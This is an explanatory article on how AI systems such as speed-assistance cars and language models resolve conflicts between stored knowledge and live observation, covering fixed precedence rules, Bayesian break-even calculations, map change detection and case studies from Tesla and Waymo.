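# Fixed precedence rules for conflicts between an AI's stored knowledge and what it observes

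## Stored knowledge, live observation and what happens when they disagree

Many AI systems use both stored knowledge and live observation. Stored knowledge, also called the prior, is what the system had before the current observation, such as a road map, facts learned in training or notes saved last week. Live observation is what the system obtains during the task, such as a camera reading, a search result or the output of a software tool. The two usually match. They conflict when they give incompatible values for the same quantity at the same time, and the system then needs a procedure, called arbitration, for turning the two values into one value or one action.

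Speed limits will serve as a running example. A car turns into a street where its map lists a limit of 50 km/h, but its camera has just read a sign as 30, and the dashboard can show only one number. The map may be an HD map, a detailed road map stored in the vehicle with lane lines, crossings, signs and limits. This is an everyday situation in Europe, where every car registered for the first time since July 2024 must carry Intelligent Speed Assistance, a system that works out the limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* (Schwarzer) reports that most cars do this by combining map data with camera recognition of signs. *Quality and Trust Indicators of Digital Road Infrastructure Data* (van de Sluis, Altgassen and Schackmann) notes that both sources are occasionally wrong and proposes a way to check one against the other.

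How much a wrong value matters depends on what the car does with it. The map supplier HERE (2022) describes three kinds of speed assistance: one displays the limit, one warns the driver, and one holds the car's speed down unless the driver presses the accelerator harder than usual. A driver can ignore a strange number on a display. But when the system controls the car's speed, the car speeds through a 30 zone if the 50 is out of date, and brakes for no reason with traffic behind it if the 30 is a misreading.

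The same conflict occurs in language models. Suppose someone asks a model for the latest version of a software library. The model's parametric memory, meaning the facts it can state from its trained weights without a document or tool, yields version 2, but a query to the package registry returns version 4. Or suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task in many steps, has a note from an earlier session that a server uses port 8080, then opens the server's configuration file and finds 9090. In the car, the map and camera are separate components, so an engineer can log both values. Parametric memory has no output of its own while the model is reading a tool result, so a tester who wants to know what the weights alone would yield has to ask the question again with the tool switched off.

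### Why the two values differ

The simplest cause of disagreement is that the stored value is stale, meaning it was correct when stored but the world has since changed. A town lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30 and workers put up the new sign, but the map in the car still holds 50. According to Schwarzer, many cars get map updates only every year and a half. Since 2023, Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, has given extra points for maps updated at least every three months. HERE updates its online speed-limit layer daily, but this helps only the cars that fetch it. A language model's weights take in no new information after training ends. In its survey of the causes of model error, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) puts the staleness of training data at over 50% after six months. That figure can only describe fast-changing material, since some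 facts, such as the birth dates of dead composers, do not change.

A store can also be wrong from the day someone filled it, for example because the surveyor typed the wrong digit or the agent's note recorded a guess. Age gives no clue to this kind of error, so a system that discounts old entries will catch many stale ones but still accept a wrong entry made yesterday. For language models, Mohsin and colleagues cite error rates of 2 to 3% in training data. They add that a model of finite size has to compress what it reads, which does the most damage to facts that follow no pattern, such as specific dates, numerical constants and the attributes of obscure people or things.

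Live observation can also be wrong. Schwarzer describes a sign-recognition system that mistook a symbol on a lorry's tarpaulin for a speed limit. The same article reports that a BMW iX2 on test read every sign correctly except one on an overhead gantry, when the sun was low. Tesla's *Speed Assist* pages for the Model 3 warn of signs behind other objects, a fogged or dirty windscreen, a vehicle close ahead that blocks the view, and digital or temporary signs in unusual formats. A camera can also miss a limit. In many European countries the sign at the edge of a town sets a limit without showing a number, and the Tesla Model Y that Schwarzer discusses does not recognise such signs. If a car's software keeps the last limit it saw until a new one appears, missing the town sign can put that limit in conflict with a correct map.

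Sometimes the stored data is accurate but the system looks up the wrong entry. Nissan's 2025 Leaf manual lists places where the car may apply the wrong speed limit, including a motorway with a parallel service road, a road split and a motorway junction. A small error in position is enough for the car to fetch the neighbouring road's limit. Live observation can fail in the same way, as when a camera on the motorway reads a sign meant for the exit. A language model that searches for a person may retrieve a page about someone else with the same name, and an agent may open a configuration file that belongs to a different project. In each case the value is correct for something else, so the mistake is hard to spot by examining the value.

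Last, the two sources may describe different quantities. A map can hold the ordinary speed limit while the sign gives the limit for lorries, for wet roads or during school hours. Van de Sluis and colleagues name time of day, vehicle type and weather as details that map data often lack. Where the map holds a conditional limit, Tesla's *Speed Assist* display shows it below the ordinary one, and the driver has to decide whether the condition applies. Similarly, two figures for a city's population may differ because one includes the suburbs. Under the definition above these are not conflicts, since the quantities differ, but a system that stores only the number cannot tell.

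The pair "50 and 30" looks the same whichever of these causes produced it, but each cause needs a different repair. If the limit has changed, the system should update the map. If the camera misread the sign, the system should discard the reading and leave the map unchanged. If the lookup was wrong, the system should repeat it. If the two values answer different questions, the system should keep both and record the condition under which each applies. HERE compares sign detections from cars with its map, and a mismatch can lead to a new limit in the map. Software does most of this work, and trained staff review the cases it cannot settle. Without some check of this kind, a camera's misreading would enter the map that other drivers use.

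### Precedence rules and fusion

A precedence rule is arbitration fixed in advance, regardless of how reliable each source is in the case at hand. Examples are "the map wins", "the newest input wins" and "the lowest limit wins". Under a map-first rule, the car in the example shows 50 whether it is sunny or foggy, and whether the map is from last week or two years ago.

Fusion is arbitration that combines the sources, weighting each by its estimated reliability. The same conflict between a camera reading of 30 and a map value of 50 could then resolve to 30 on a clear day with an old map, and to 50 when the camera only glimpsed the sign through spray. For a speed limit, the system adds up the evidence for each candidate value and picks the best supported one. It doesn't average them, because neither source supports a limit of 40. The sources should be calibrated for this to work, so that claims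 made with 90% confidence are true nine times in ten. If the camera assigns 99% confidence to every reading, it will override a good map whenever it misreads a sign.

The design by van de Sluis and colleagues shows what estimating reliability can involve. It takes speed limits from a camera, a map and a digital message from the road operator. Software gives each of the three values a belief score, compares them and considers the situation, so a 30 sign on a motorway counts as implausible. A separate trust score tracks each source's record over time, and a source that has performed badly must perform correctly for a while before its score recovers. The paper describes the system before its road tests and gives no figure for how often the system picks the right limit.

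### The four cases

Stored knowledge and live observation can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. A source is right only if it gives the correct answer to the question the system must act on, here the speed limit for this car in this lane at this moment. A sign that correctly shows the limit for lorries is wrong in this sense if the system applies it to a car.

| Case | Map | Camera | True limit | Always follow the map | Always follow the camera |
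|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 | right | right |
| Only the store right (the camera misread a sign) | 50 | 30 | 50 | right | wrong |
| Only the observation right (the town lowered the limit) | 50 | 30 | 30 | wrong | right |
| Both wrong (the town raised the limit to 80 and the camera read the 8 as a 3) | 50 | 30 | 80 | wrong | wrong |

Neither fixed preference succeeds in all four cases. The map-first car fails whenever only the camera is right, the camera-first car fails whenever only the map is right, and both fail in the bottom row. Fusion fails there too if it must output one of the two values. The remaining options are to consult a third source or to abstain, which means reporting that the value is unknown or disputed. Abstaining has a drawback, since a car still has to travel at some speed. Mohsin and colleagues also note that many language model benchmarks mark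 an expression of uncertainty the same as a wrong answer, which rewards a confident guess over abstaining.

The two sources can also be wrong in the same way, so no conflict appears and the system never applies its precedence rule. This is more likely when they share an origin. For example, if a supplier corrects its map from camera detections and many cameras misread the same damaged sign, the map and the camera will agree on a false speed limit.

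In an invented example of 1,000 stretches of road, both sources are right on 950, only the camera is right on 30, only the map is right on 15, and both are wrong, with different values, on 5. The camera-first car is wrong on 20 stretches (15 plus 5) and the map-first car on 35 (30 plus 5). A car that always picked the correct value when either source had it would be wrong on 5. The camera is right 98% of the time overall, but the choice between sources matters only on the 50 stretches where their values differ, and there the camera is right on 30, or 60%. A source's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in a conflict, which is what matters when choosing a rule.

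Measuring that second figure requires knowing the correct answer, which a system on the road does not have. Testers can measure it through conflict injection, in which they deliberately make two sources disagree when they already know the correct answer, then record which source the system follows. They have to corrupt each source in turn. If every injected conflict is a stale map, a camera-first rule scores 100%, and so would a system that could not read its map at all.

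### Who chooses the rule

For most drivers, the carmaker decides how the car resolves conflicts between its map and its sensor. The EU regulation that makes speed assistance compulsory sets performance requirements but, according to van de Sluis and colleagues, does not specify which sources a maker must use. HERE interprets the regulation as giving the vehicle's sensor the main role, with map data in support. It also says that the vehicle's software determines what preference each source gets and how to treat conflicting information, and that this can vary by vehicle type. Two cars from different makers could therefore pass the same pair of signs with the same map and lawfully show different limits.

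Some open-source projects let the driver choose which source takes precedence. openpilot is a driver-assistance system that runs on an add-on device in more than 300 car models. sunnypilot (2024), a modified version maintained by volunteers, added a "speed limit source selector" in its November 2023 release, with which the driver sets the "precedence order of sources" for adapting the cruising speed. This is a strict precedence rule because the order stays the same whether the mappers last checked a street yesterday or years ago. The next month's release applied the choice of source to speed warnings as well. *Speed Limit Assist*, the documentation for batpilot, a project derived from sunnypilot, describes a similar setting in the newer version of the feature. It gives OpenStreetMap (the volunteer-made world map), navigation data and vision as examples of sources a user might rank. Neither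 project's description of the setting mentions an option to take the lowest or highest value. sunnypilot also offers a mode in which the driver confirms each new limit before the car adopts it.

FrogPilot, another modified version of openpilot, draws speed limits from downloaded OpenStreetMap data, from the online map service Mapbox and, on some cars, from the vehicle's own dashboard. Its description doesn't mention a user-set order for these sources or an option to use the lowest or highest value, though the software may have these features. It does list three options for when no limit is available: keep the speed the driver set, keep the last known limit, or let the driving model estimate one.

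The release notes give a partial order of precedence. FrogPilot's *June 21st, 2025 Update* (2025) introduced Mapbox as an optional fallback, which the software consults only when neither the dashboard nor the offline map supplies a speed limit. This fallback is a precedence rule that always ranks Mapbox last. A disagreement between Mapbox and the other two sources can never affect the car's speed, because the software does not query Mapbox while another value exists. The notes do not specify whether the dashboard or the offline map takes precedence.

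FrogPilot applies a clearer preference when it collects corrections for the map. Since FrogPilot's *August 9th, 2025 Update* (2025), a tool in the software has logged an OpenStreetMap limit as incorrect whenever it doesn't match the dashboard or Mapbox, whichever of the causes above produced the mismatch. The dashboard is also a questionable standard for checking the map. Most cars combine a camera with a map of their own, so the limit on the dashboard may already reflect the carmaker's choice between the two, and a mismatch may only mean that the carmaker's map is older than OpenStreetMap.

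## When a fixed rule is good enough

Always preferring the map or always preferring the camera does no harm if the same source is the better choice in every conflict the car will encounter. The better source depends on how often the stored value is out of date, how often the sensor misreads, and how serious each kind of mistake is. With estimates of these, a short calculation gives the best rule. The rates in the speed-limit example below are illustrative.

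### How likely is it that the limit really changed?

The map lists 50 and the camera has just read 30. To keep things simple, suppose that the limit is either still 50 or has fallen to 30. The calculation needs three rates:

- s is the chance that the map is stale here, so that the limit is now 30. Take 0.5%.
- h is the chance that the camera reads 30 when the limit is 30. Take 95%.
- f is the chance that the camera reads 30 when the limit is still 50. Start with 1%.

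Now suppose the map lists a limit of 50 on 100,000 stretches of road. The limit has fallen on 500 of them, and the camera reads the new sign correctly on 475. The limit is still 50 on the other 99,500, but the camera misreads it as 30 on 995. The car therefore meets 1,470 conflicts, and the camera is right in 475 of them, or 32%. Although the camera reads 95% of changed signs correctly, most conflicts are camera errors because unchanged stretches outnumber changed ones by 199 to 1.

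Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

chance that the limit is 30, given a reading of 30 = s·h / (s·h + (1 − s)·f)

The answer depends heavily on f. In the table, a car is assumed to keep the map's value when its camera misses the new sign, so both rules fail on those 25 stretches.

| False readings (f) | Chance that the limit is 30 | Errors per 100,000, always follow the map | Errors per 100,000, always follow the camera |
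|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 500 | about 125 |
| 1% | 32% | 500 | 1,020 |
| 5% | 9% | 500 | 5,000 |

The two rules do equally well when s·h equals (1 − s)·f. Here, that happens when f is about 0.48%, or one false 30 in roughly 210 stretches. The camera should take precedence if false readings are rarer than that, and the map should if they are more common.

The other rate, h, matters much less than f. If the camera caught only 75% of changed signs instead of 95%, the 32% would drop to 27%, whereas cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise the 32% to 83%. The formula depends on the ratio of h to f. Any usable camera has an h somewhere near 1, but f can easily differ by a factor of ten or fifty between cameras. Someone choosing between a map-first and a camera-first rule therefore learns more from counting false readings than from counting missed signs.

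The European tests for speed assistance give a fair idea of h but very little idea of f. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) has testers drive the car past at least three kinds of speed-limit sign whose positions are not in its map. The system must determine the new limit within two seconds of passing each sign. A car that always followed its camera could pass this test, no matter how often the camera saw signs that weren't there. False readings count against the car only in a separate drive on public roads, where it must have the correct limit for 90% of the total distance and at least 80% on each of three road types. That figure combines errors from every cause, so it can't be used to work out f.

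### What each mistake costs

The table counts all errors equally, but driving at 50 in a 30 zone is worse than driving at 30 in a 50 zone. The comparison should weight errors by how bad they are.

Call the chance that the limit is really 30 p. If the car adopts 30, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and pays the cost of going too slowly. If it keeps 50, it is wrong with probability p and pays the cost of going too fast. Adopting 30 has the lower expected cost when

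cost of too fast / cost of too slow > (1 − p) / p

With f at 1%, p is 32% and the right-hand side is about 2.1. The car should take the lower value only if driving 50 in a 30 zone is more than about 2.1 times as bad as driving 30 in a 50 zone. With f at 5%, it has to be more than about 10.5 times as bad. With f at 0.1%, it only has to be more than 0.21 times as bad, so the car should slow down even if driving too slowly were four times as bad as driving too fast.

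Suppose the carmaker judges speeding to be five times as bad as driving too slowly. At an f of 1%, keeping 50 has an expected loss of 0.32 × 5, or about 1.6, and adopting 30 has an expected loss of 0.68, so the car should slow down. At an f of 5%, the expected losses are about 0.44 for keeping 50 and 0.91 for adopting 30, so the car should keep its speed. The carmaker's values are the same in both calculations, so the decision changes only because the camera is different.

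All of this fits in a single condition. The car should follow the camera's 30 when

(s / (1 − s)) × (h / f) × (cost of too fast / cost of too slow) > 1

A fixed rule is the best policy if this product stays on the same side of 1 in every situation the car will meet, no matter how far from 1 it is. A carmaker with only rough estimates of the three factors can therefore still be confident in a rule if those estimates put the product far from 1, such as at 20 or 0.05. If they put it at 0.9, small errors could reverse the choice, but the two rules would then perform nearly equally well.

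The condition changes when the map has 30 and the camera reads 50. At the same rates, with f at 1%, the chance that the limit really rose is again 32%. Keeping the lower value is now right as long as speeding is more than about 0.48 times as bad as going too slowly, which few people would dispute. So a carmaker who always picks the lower number needs a much stronger view about how bad speeding is when that number comes from the camera than when it comes from the map.

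Real figures for the harms are hard to find. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) cites a European Transport Safety Council finding that a pedestrian is five times as likely to die in a collision at 50 km/h as in one at 30 km/h. Putting that 5 straight into the formula would be a mistake, because it applies only once a collision has happened, and a car at 50 km/h is also more likely to have one. It also covers only one half of the ratio. The other half includes lost time, the risk from traffic behind and the driver's annoyance.

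Annoyance may be the largest of these. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts encourage drivers to switch speed assistance off. A driver who does that loses the correct warnings along with the false ones, so a false 30 can do far more harm than the few seconds of delay. The European Commission limits this by requiring the system to come back on each time the driver starts the car, but drivers can make a habit of switching it off.

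A misreading also has different consequences in a car that only warns and one that controls its own speed. The Commission's rules allow a speed-control system to slow the car by at most 3 metres per second squared. At that rate a car goes from 50 to 30 km/h in just under two seconds, which is unpleasant for a driver following closely. In a car that only warns, the same misreading produces a flashing symbol and a sound lasting at most five seconds. A carmaker could reasonably let the camera override the map in the car that only warns and require more evidence in the car that brakes, even if both have identical maps and cameras.

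### When changes are rare

The chance s of meeting an outdated entry has been 0.5% so far. It is much smaller for some kinds of stored knowledge, and there even a good detector gives poor results.

Suppose a car's map is divided into square tiles 30 metres across, and 5.5 in every 100,000 tiles the car enters are out of date, the rate that *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) estimated for lane markings and pedestrian crossings on city streets. Suppose also that the car has a detector that catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged tiles. Over a million tiles, the detector would catch about 50 of the 55 changes and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be right.

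If a car treated its map as wrong at every alarm, it would be mistaken 199 times out of 200. For half its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000 tiles, 200 times lower than 1%.

The 90% and 1% are also generous. In a test on real map changes visible to the front camera, the best detector Lambert and Hays trained correctly classified 72% of changed scenes and 74% of unchanged ones. If it performed the same way on tiles, it would find about 40 of the 55 changes and raise some 260,000 false alarms, or one correct alarm in about 6,500. This estimate is crude because their test scored frames a few metres apart rather than tiles. They say such a model is still far from accurate enough to use in a vehicle. Newer detectors may well do better, but a detector would have to improve enormously before its alarms alone could justify overruling the map.

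Repeated alarms are strong evidence if their errors are independent. With a detector that catches 90% of real changes and raises false alarms on 1% of unchanged tiles, each further alarm on the same tile multiplies the odds of a real change by 90. The chance of a real change is 0.5% after one alarm, 31% after two, and 98% after three. A fleet that waits for three cars to report the same change can therefore trust the report, but a single car can't rely on its own alarm. However, it is doubtful that the errors are independent. If old paint showing through the asphalt triggers a false alarm in one car, it will probably do the same in the next car with the same camera and software, so three alarms may carry little more information than one.

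The map-first rule is still not safe for every purpose. If following an outdated crossing on the map could kill someone, the cost ratio might outweigh a product of the other two factors as small as 1 in 200. But because changes are rare, a detector's success at catching them is not enough on its own to justify letting it overrule the map.

### When the weaker sources can be ignored

With only two sources and constant weights, a weighted vote works the same as a precedence rule, because the source with more weight wins every disagreement. Weighting two sources can work better than ranking them in a fixed order only if the weights change from case to case.

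With three or more sources, the weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest. Drivers who rank several sources in sunnypilot's settings are using what decision theorists call a lexicographic rule, named after the way a dictionary orders words. The rule goes through the sources in a fixed order and follows the first one that settles the question, regardless of the others. Psychologists studied such rules as models of human choice, for example when someone has to guess which of two houses will gain more value. The best-known version, "take the best", uses the clues in order of how often each has pointed to the right answer.

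Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out when deciding by clues in a fixed order always gives the same choice as the full weighted sum. According to Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, each clue must take only two values, and its weight must be larger than the sum of all the weights after it. The weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 qualify, because 1 is more than 0.875, 0.5 is more than 0.375, and 0.25 is more than 0.125. Later clues can then never reverse a choice based on an earlier one.

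The condition carries over to a car with three sources for the speed limit. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022), a paper on academic peer review, restates the standard result that if voters err independently and everyone knows exactly how accurate each one is, the best vote weights each voter by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so a fixed rule that follows the top source is good enough if that source's odds exceed the product of the other two sources' odds.

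In an invented example, a car must choose between two speed limits that are equally likely beforehand. Its dashboard is right 99% of the time (odds of 99 to 1), a downloaded map 90% (9 to 1) and an online map 80% (4 to 1). When both maps contradict the dashboard, their combined odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, which is less than 99 to 1. The dashboard is still right in 73% of such cases, so ranking it first loses no accuracy. If the dashboard is right only 95% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1, and ranking it first picks the less likely limit whenever both maps agree against it. A car that always follows the dashboard is then wrong 5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a car that weighs all three sources.

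Şimşek tested how often the condition holds, using 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sports and transport. For each dataset, Şimşek used regression to weight the clues that predict which of two objects scores higher, then compared the prediction from the full weighted sum with the prediction from only the first clue on which the objects differed. With the clues reduced to two values each, only 17% of the fitted models on average met the strict condition, and in 32 of the datasets practically none did. Yet the two methods made the same prediction in 93% of comparisons on average.

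That number is encouraging for fixed orders, with some reservations. In about half of the comparisons, all the clues pointed the same way or the objects were identical, so there was no conflict to resolve. In the rest, the averages imply that the fixed order gave a different answer from the full sum roughly one time in seven. The order also came from the fitted weights, so the most important clue was already known. Şimşek notes that the results show simple rules can succeed, but not that a particular rule will.

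Schmitt and Martignon also proved that no efficient algorithm can get within any constant factor of the best order for a lexicographic rule unless P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. This hardly affects a car with three sources, because an engineer can try all six possible orders, but twenty sources can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways.

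### Where one order is not enough

The biggest weakness of a fixed rule is that s, h and f are averages over very different situations. *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, from Kia's online manual, lists sun glare, weak headlamps at night, sharp curves and a shaking vehicle among the conditions that can make the system fail. A camera might misread the speed limit on one stretch of road in a thousand on a clear day, and on one in twenty when the sun is low ahead.

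Suppose that 90% of stretches are clear, with an f of 0.1%, and 10% are difficult, with an f of 5%, while s is 0.5% and h is 95% throughout. The average f is then 0.59%, just above the break-even, so an engineer who knew only the average would choose the map. Over 100,000 stretches, the map-first car makes 500 errors and the camera-first car makes 612. A car that follows its camera on clear stretches and its map on difficult ones makes 162. Even if that car recognised only half of the difficult stretches and treated the rest as clear, it would make 387 errors, fewer than with either fixed rule.

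Tests of finished cars suggest that reliability does vary in this way. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that the British safety body Thatcham Research drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and checked the displayed limit at each change of limit. The worst car was right over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes, and the best was right over 98.4% of the distance and at 90.3% of the changes. These figures describe the whole system, after the software has chosen between map and camera, so they are not estimates of h or f. But they show that an average over distance can hide much worse performance where the limit changes, which is where a driver most needs the right number.

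How quickly a stored map goes out of date also varies by place. In Lambert and Hays's data, 6.8 in every 1,000 regularly visited tiles in Pittsburgh changed within five months, against 0.7 in Palo Alto. Outdated entries accumulate over time. If limits are lowered on 1% of stretches each year and f is 1%, the map should take precedence for about the first twelve and a half months after an update, and the camera should after that. The European Commission requires carmakers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years of a car's life, after which they may charge. If an owner stops updating the map, a map-first rule that was right when the car was sold will be wrong once the map passes the switching point.

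A high chance that the stored value is out of date (s) can outweigh a high rate of false readings (f). At roadworks, the limit may differ from the map on, say, 20% of stretches. Even if dirt and clutter raise the camera's false-reading rate to 5%, a reading of 30 that conflicts with the map is correct 83% of the time, the same as on an ordinary road with an excellent camera. A rule that distrusted the camera in difficult conditions would usually choose the wrong limit in these conflicts.

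Shared errors are harder to deal with. The calculations above assume the camera's mistakes are unrelated to the state of the map. But Kia lists new roads and roads under construction as places where its system may fail, and maps are also likely to be out of date there. The chance that both sources are wrong is therefore higher than multiplying their separate error rates would suggest. Shared errors can also change the result of a vote. In the earlier example, the two maps together outweighed the 95% dashboard. If the online map copies its limits from the downloaded one, its agreement adds no evidence, the maps' combined odds fall from 36 to 9, and the dashboard should take precedence.

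One advantage of fixed rules is that they need no estimate of reliability while the car is moving. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* calls the assumption of exactly known competence "highly unrealistic", and a car that gets its estimates wrong can do worse than one that makes none. Suppose a car weighs its sources but assumes an f of 0.1% at all times. When glare pushes the real f to 5%, the car assigns 83% confidence to a reading of 30 that is right 9% of the time, and slows down in a 50 zone where a map-first car would have kept its speed.

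## Stored knowledge always wins

A car can put its map first by comparing the map's 50 with the camera's 30 and keeping the 50. It can also use the map earlier, to list the possible answers, and then use its sensors only to choose among them. This second use is harder to notice because an observation that contradicts the map never becomes a candidate, so the software has no conflict to record.

### How the store limits the answers

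An HD map holds each lane as a pair of boundary lines, with links to the lanes that follow it. A self-driving car can treat these lanes as legal "rails", as Lambert and Hays put it, and plan only routes that run along them. The car uses its cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to locate itself on its rail, find the vehicles ahead and determine how fast it can go, but these sensors can't add or remove a rail. If a road crew repaints three lanes as two, the planner still chooses among three.

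The map's drivable area is a coarser version of the same thing. In the maps that Lambert and Hays released, it is an outline around every surface where a vehicle can drive without damage, including road shoulders. A planner that relies on such an outline treats the space inside it as usable unless a sensor detects an obstacle there, and ignores the space outside it even when the sensors show empty tarmac.

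Parametric memory can play the same role in a language model. For example, a model may remember version 2 of a software library but find version 4 in the package registry. If its memory takes precedence, its answer may still mention version 4, but only in a way that fits what it remembers, such as by calling it a preview release. The search then doesn't change which version the model treats as current.

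### What the rule buys

At 100 km/h, a camera that can read a sign from 100 metres away gives the car less than four seconds' notice, while a map can list the speed limits for the whole journey. The map also works when snow covers the lane markings or fog hides the signs, and it can hold facts that no sign displays, such as a town's default limit. Lambert and Hays's maps include lane boundaries that have no paint and label them "implicit".

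The alternative is to build the map from the sensors while driving. Lambert and Hays point out that a map made this way cannot include anything a lorry or building blocks from view at that moment. People can also check a stored map before any car relies on it, which they cannot do with a camera reading half a second old.

### How often an HD map is out of date

Lambert and Hays built their dataset, *Trust, but Verify*, from recordings by the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company, between May 2020 and March 2021. Its 1,043 recordings, called logs, average 54 seconds and come from Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. They cover about 290 km of driving and contain 7.8 million images. Each log includes the map that the car carried at the time. Three separate panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and described the places where the road no longer matched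 that map, and more than 200 logs contain such a change.

The table shows how many map tiles per 1,000 changed within five months in each city, based on the fleet's data. Each tile is 30 metres square.

| City | Tiles the fleet visited at least five times | Tiles the fleet visited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 2.7 |
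| Austin | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The right-hand column is lower, probably because a fleet misses changes in places it rarely goes. At Pittsburgh's rate, a 10 km route of about 333 tiles would have two changed tiles after five months, though both might belong to one repainted stretch. The rate of 5.5 in 100,000 from the previous section is instead the chance of meeting a change each time a car enters a tile, or roughly one change per 540 km of city driving.

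These rates probably understate how much of a map goes out of date. Lambert and Hays left out roadworks and traffic signs, reasoning that the car's own object detection should handle them.

### Map first, unless a detector fires

The usual fix still gives the map precedence but adds a change detector, a program that compares the map with live sensor data and raises an alarm when they don't match. After an alarm, the car can rely on its sensors for that stretch of road, slow down or ask a person for help. The mapping team can also use the alarm to find where the map may need updating.

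Real changes are too rare to train such a detector, so Lambert and Hays made artificial ones. They took logs with accurate maps, kept the sensor data unchanged and altered the map in one of six ways: deleting a lane marking, changing its colour, switching it between dashed and solid, adding a bicycle lane, deleting a crossing or adding one. Rules kept the edits plausible; for example, a new crossing had to run at right angles to the lane and usually lay near a junction. The detector then learned to classify each pair of map and sensor data as matching or not.

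The detectors were tested on both invented and real changes. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on changed scenes and the accuracy on unchanged scenes, so guessing scores 50%. Front-view detectors had to judge only what the front camera could see, while overhead detectors had to judge everything within 20 metres of the car.

| Detector | Invented changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Front view, map and camera combined from the start (best on real changes) | 84% | 73% |
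| Overhead view, map and camera combined from the start | 91% | 67% |
| Front view, map and camera processed separately, then combined | 81% | 50% |
| Front view, map only | 84% | 54% |
| Overhead view, map only | 89% | 58% |

The map-only detectors scored up to 89% on the invented changes without any view of the road, because they had learned to recognise signs of an edited map, such as asymmetrical crossings. A high score on invented changes is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find real ones. The detector that processed map and camera data separately scored 81% on invented changes but performed at chance on real ones.

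Map errors are rare, so most alarms are false, and even a much better detector would have to cope with this. A detector trained on six kinds of error may also miss a seventh, such as a street that has become one-way. A removed marking and a marking behind a parked van both look like missing paint, so Lambert and Hays used lidar distances to exclude hidden map elements from the comparison. They also assumed that the car knows its exact position. An error of a metre or two would shift the whole map against the camera image and could look like a change. An alarm indicates only that the map is wrong, so the car still needs another source for the right value.

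*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) still describes reliable detection of every change as an open problem. In the paper, a golf cart drives around a university campus and predicts lane lines and crossings from its sensors. Software adds up the predictions over many frames, compares the result with the stored map in 30-metre squares and flags the squares with poor agreement. A person then lays the new lines over the old map and decides which to keep, because poor agreement can also mean that the prediction is bad. At one junction under construction, the system drew the narrowed road correctly, but it drew a distorted road where traffic barriers blocked the view.

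### Tesla's whitelist

Tesla announced in *Upgrading Autopilot* (September 2016) that its cars would start using radar as a primary sensor, able to trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. This risked false alarms. When a road dips under a bridge or an overhead sign, the radar detects a large stationary object straight ahead, and neither GPS nor the navigation map has accurate enough height data to establish that the car will pass underneath.

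Tesla's solution was a stored list of places. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reprints the passage describing it. At first, the cars would only note the position of signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Each car's computer would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "geocoded whitelist". Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly on radar alone.

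The post describes a plan and reports no crash in which the list played a part. The passage does not explain what the brakes do at a listed location. The name implies that the car ignores the radar return there, and Digital Trends described the cars as learning to "log and disregard" such objects. The passage also does not specify whether an entry covers a place or a particular radar echo at that place. If it covers the place, the radar system could miss a lorry stopped under a listed sign, whereas the lorry might still stand out as new if the entry covers the echo.

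The passage gives a rule for adding objects to the list but none for removing them. Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes* noted at the time that the scheme depended on the roads staying the same.

### The Waymo pole

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. The crash report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, gives the speed as 8 mph (13 km/h). Waymo then recalled the software and the map of all 672 of its driverless-capable vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four things were true at once:

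1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole lay in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The recall report leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank. A Waymo spokesperson told The Robot Report that it was "a mapping and software issue". Safe Autonomy's *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a safety engineer's blog, argues instead that the map was right to mark the alley as drivable, since cars can use its whole surface apart from the occasional pole, and that changing the map was only a workaround. On this account, the car recognised the pole but had a wrong setting for how bad it would be to hit one. The recall report confirms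 that the car gave the pole a low score for this, but not the post's explanation, which the post itself calls speculation.

The documents support putting most of the blame on the scoring. The car's sensors had found the pole, and a correct score should have made the car avoid it whatever the map contained. A hard edge in the map would have prevented this crash, but not a crash into a badly scored pole anywhere else the map lacked an edge. The map still shares some blame, because Waymo describes its map fix as making sure that the map meets the company's own specifications near poles, which suggests that the map did not meet them in that alley.

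The map showed the space as drivable, and the perception system treated the pole as harmless. Both were wrong in the same direction, so there was no conflict between stored knowledge and observation for a precedence rule to settle.

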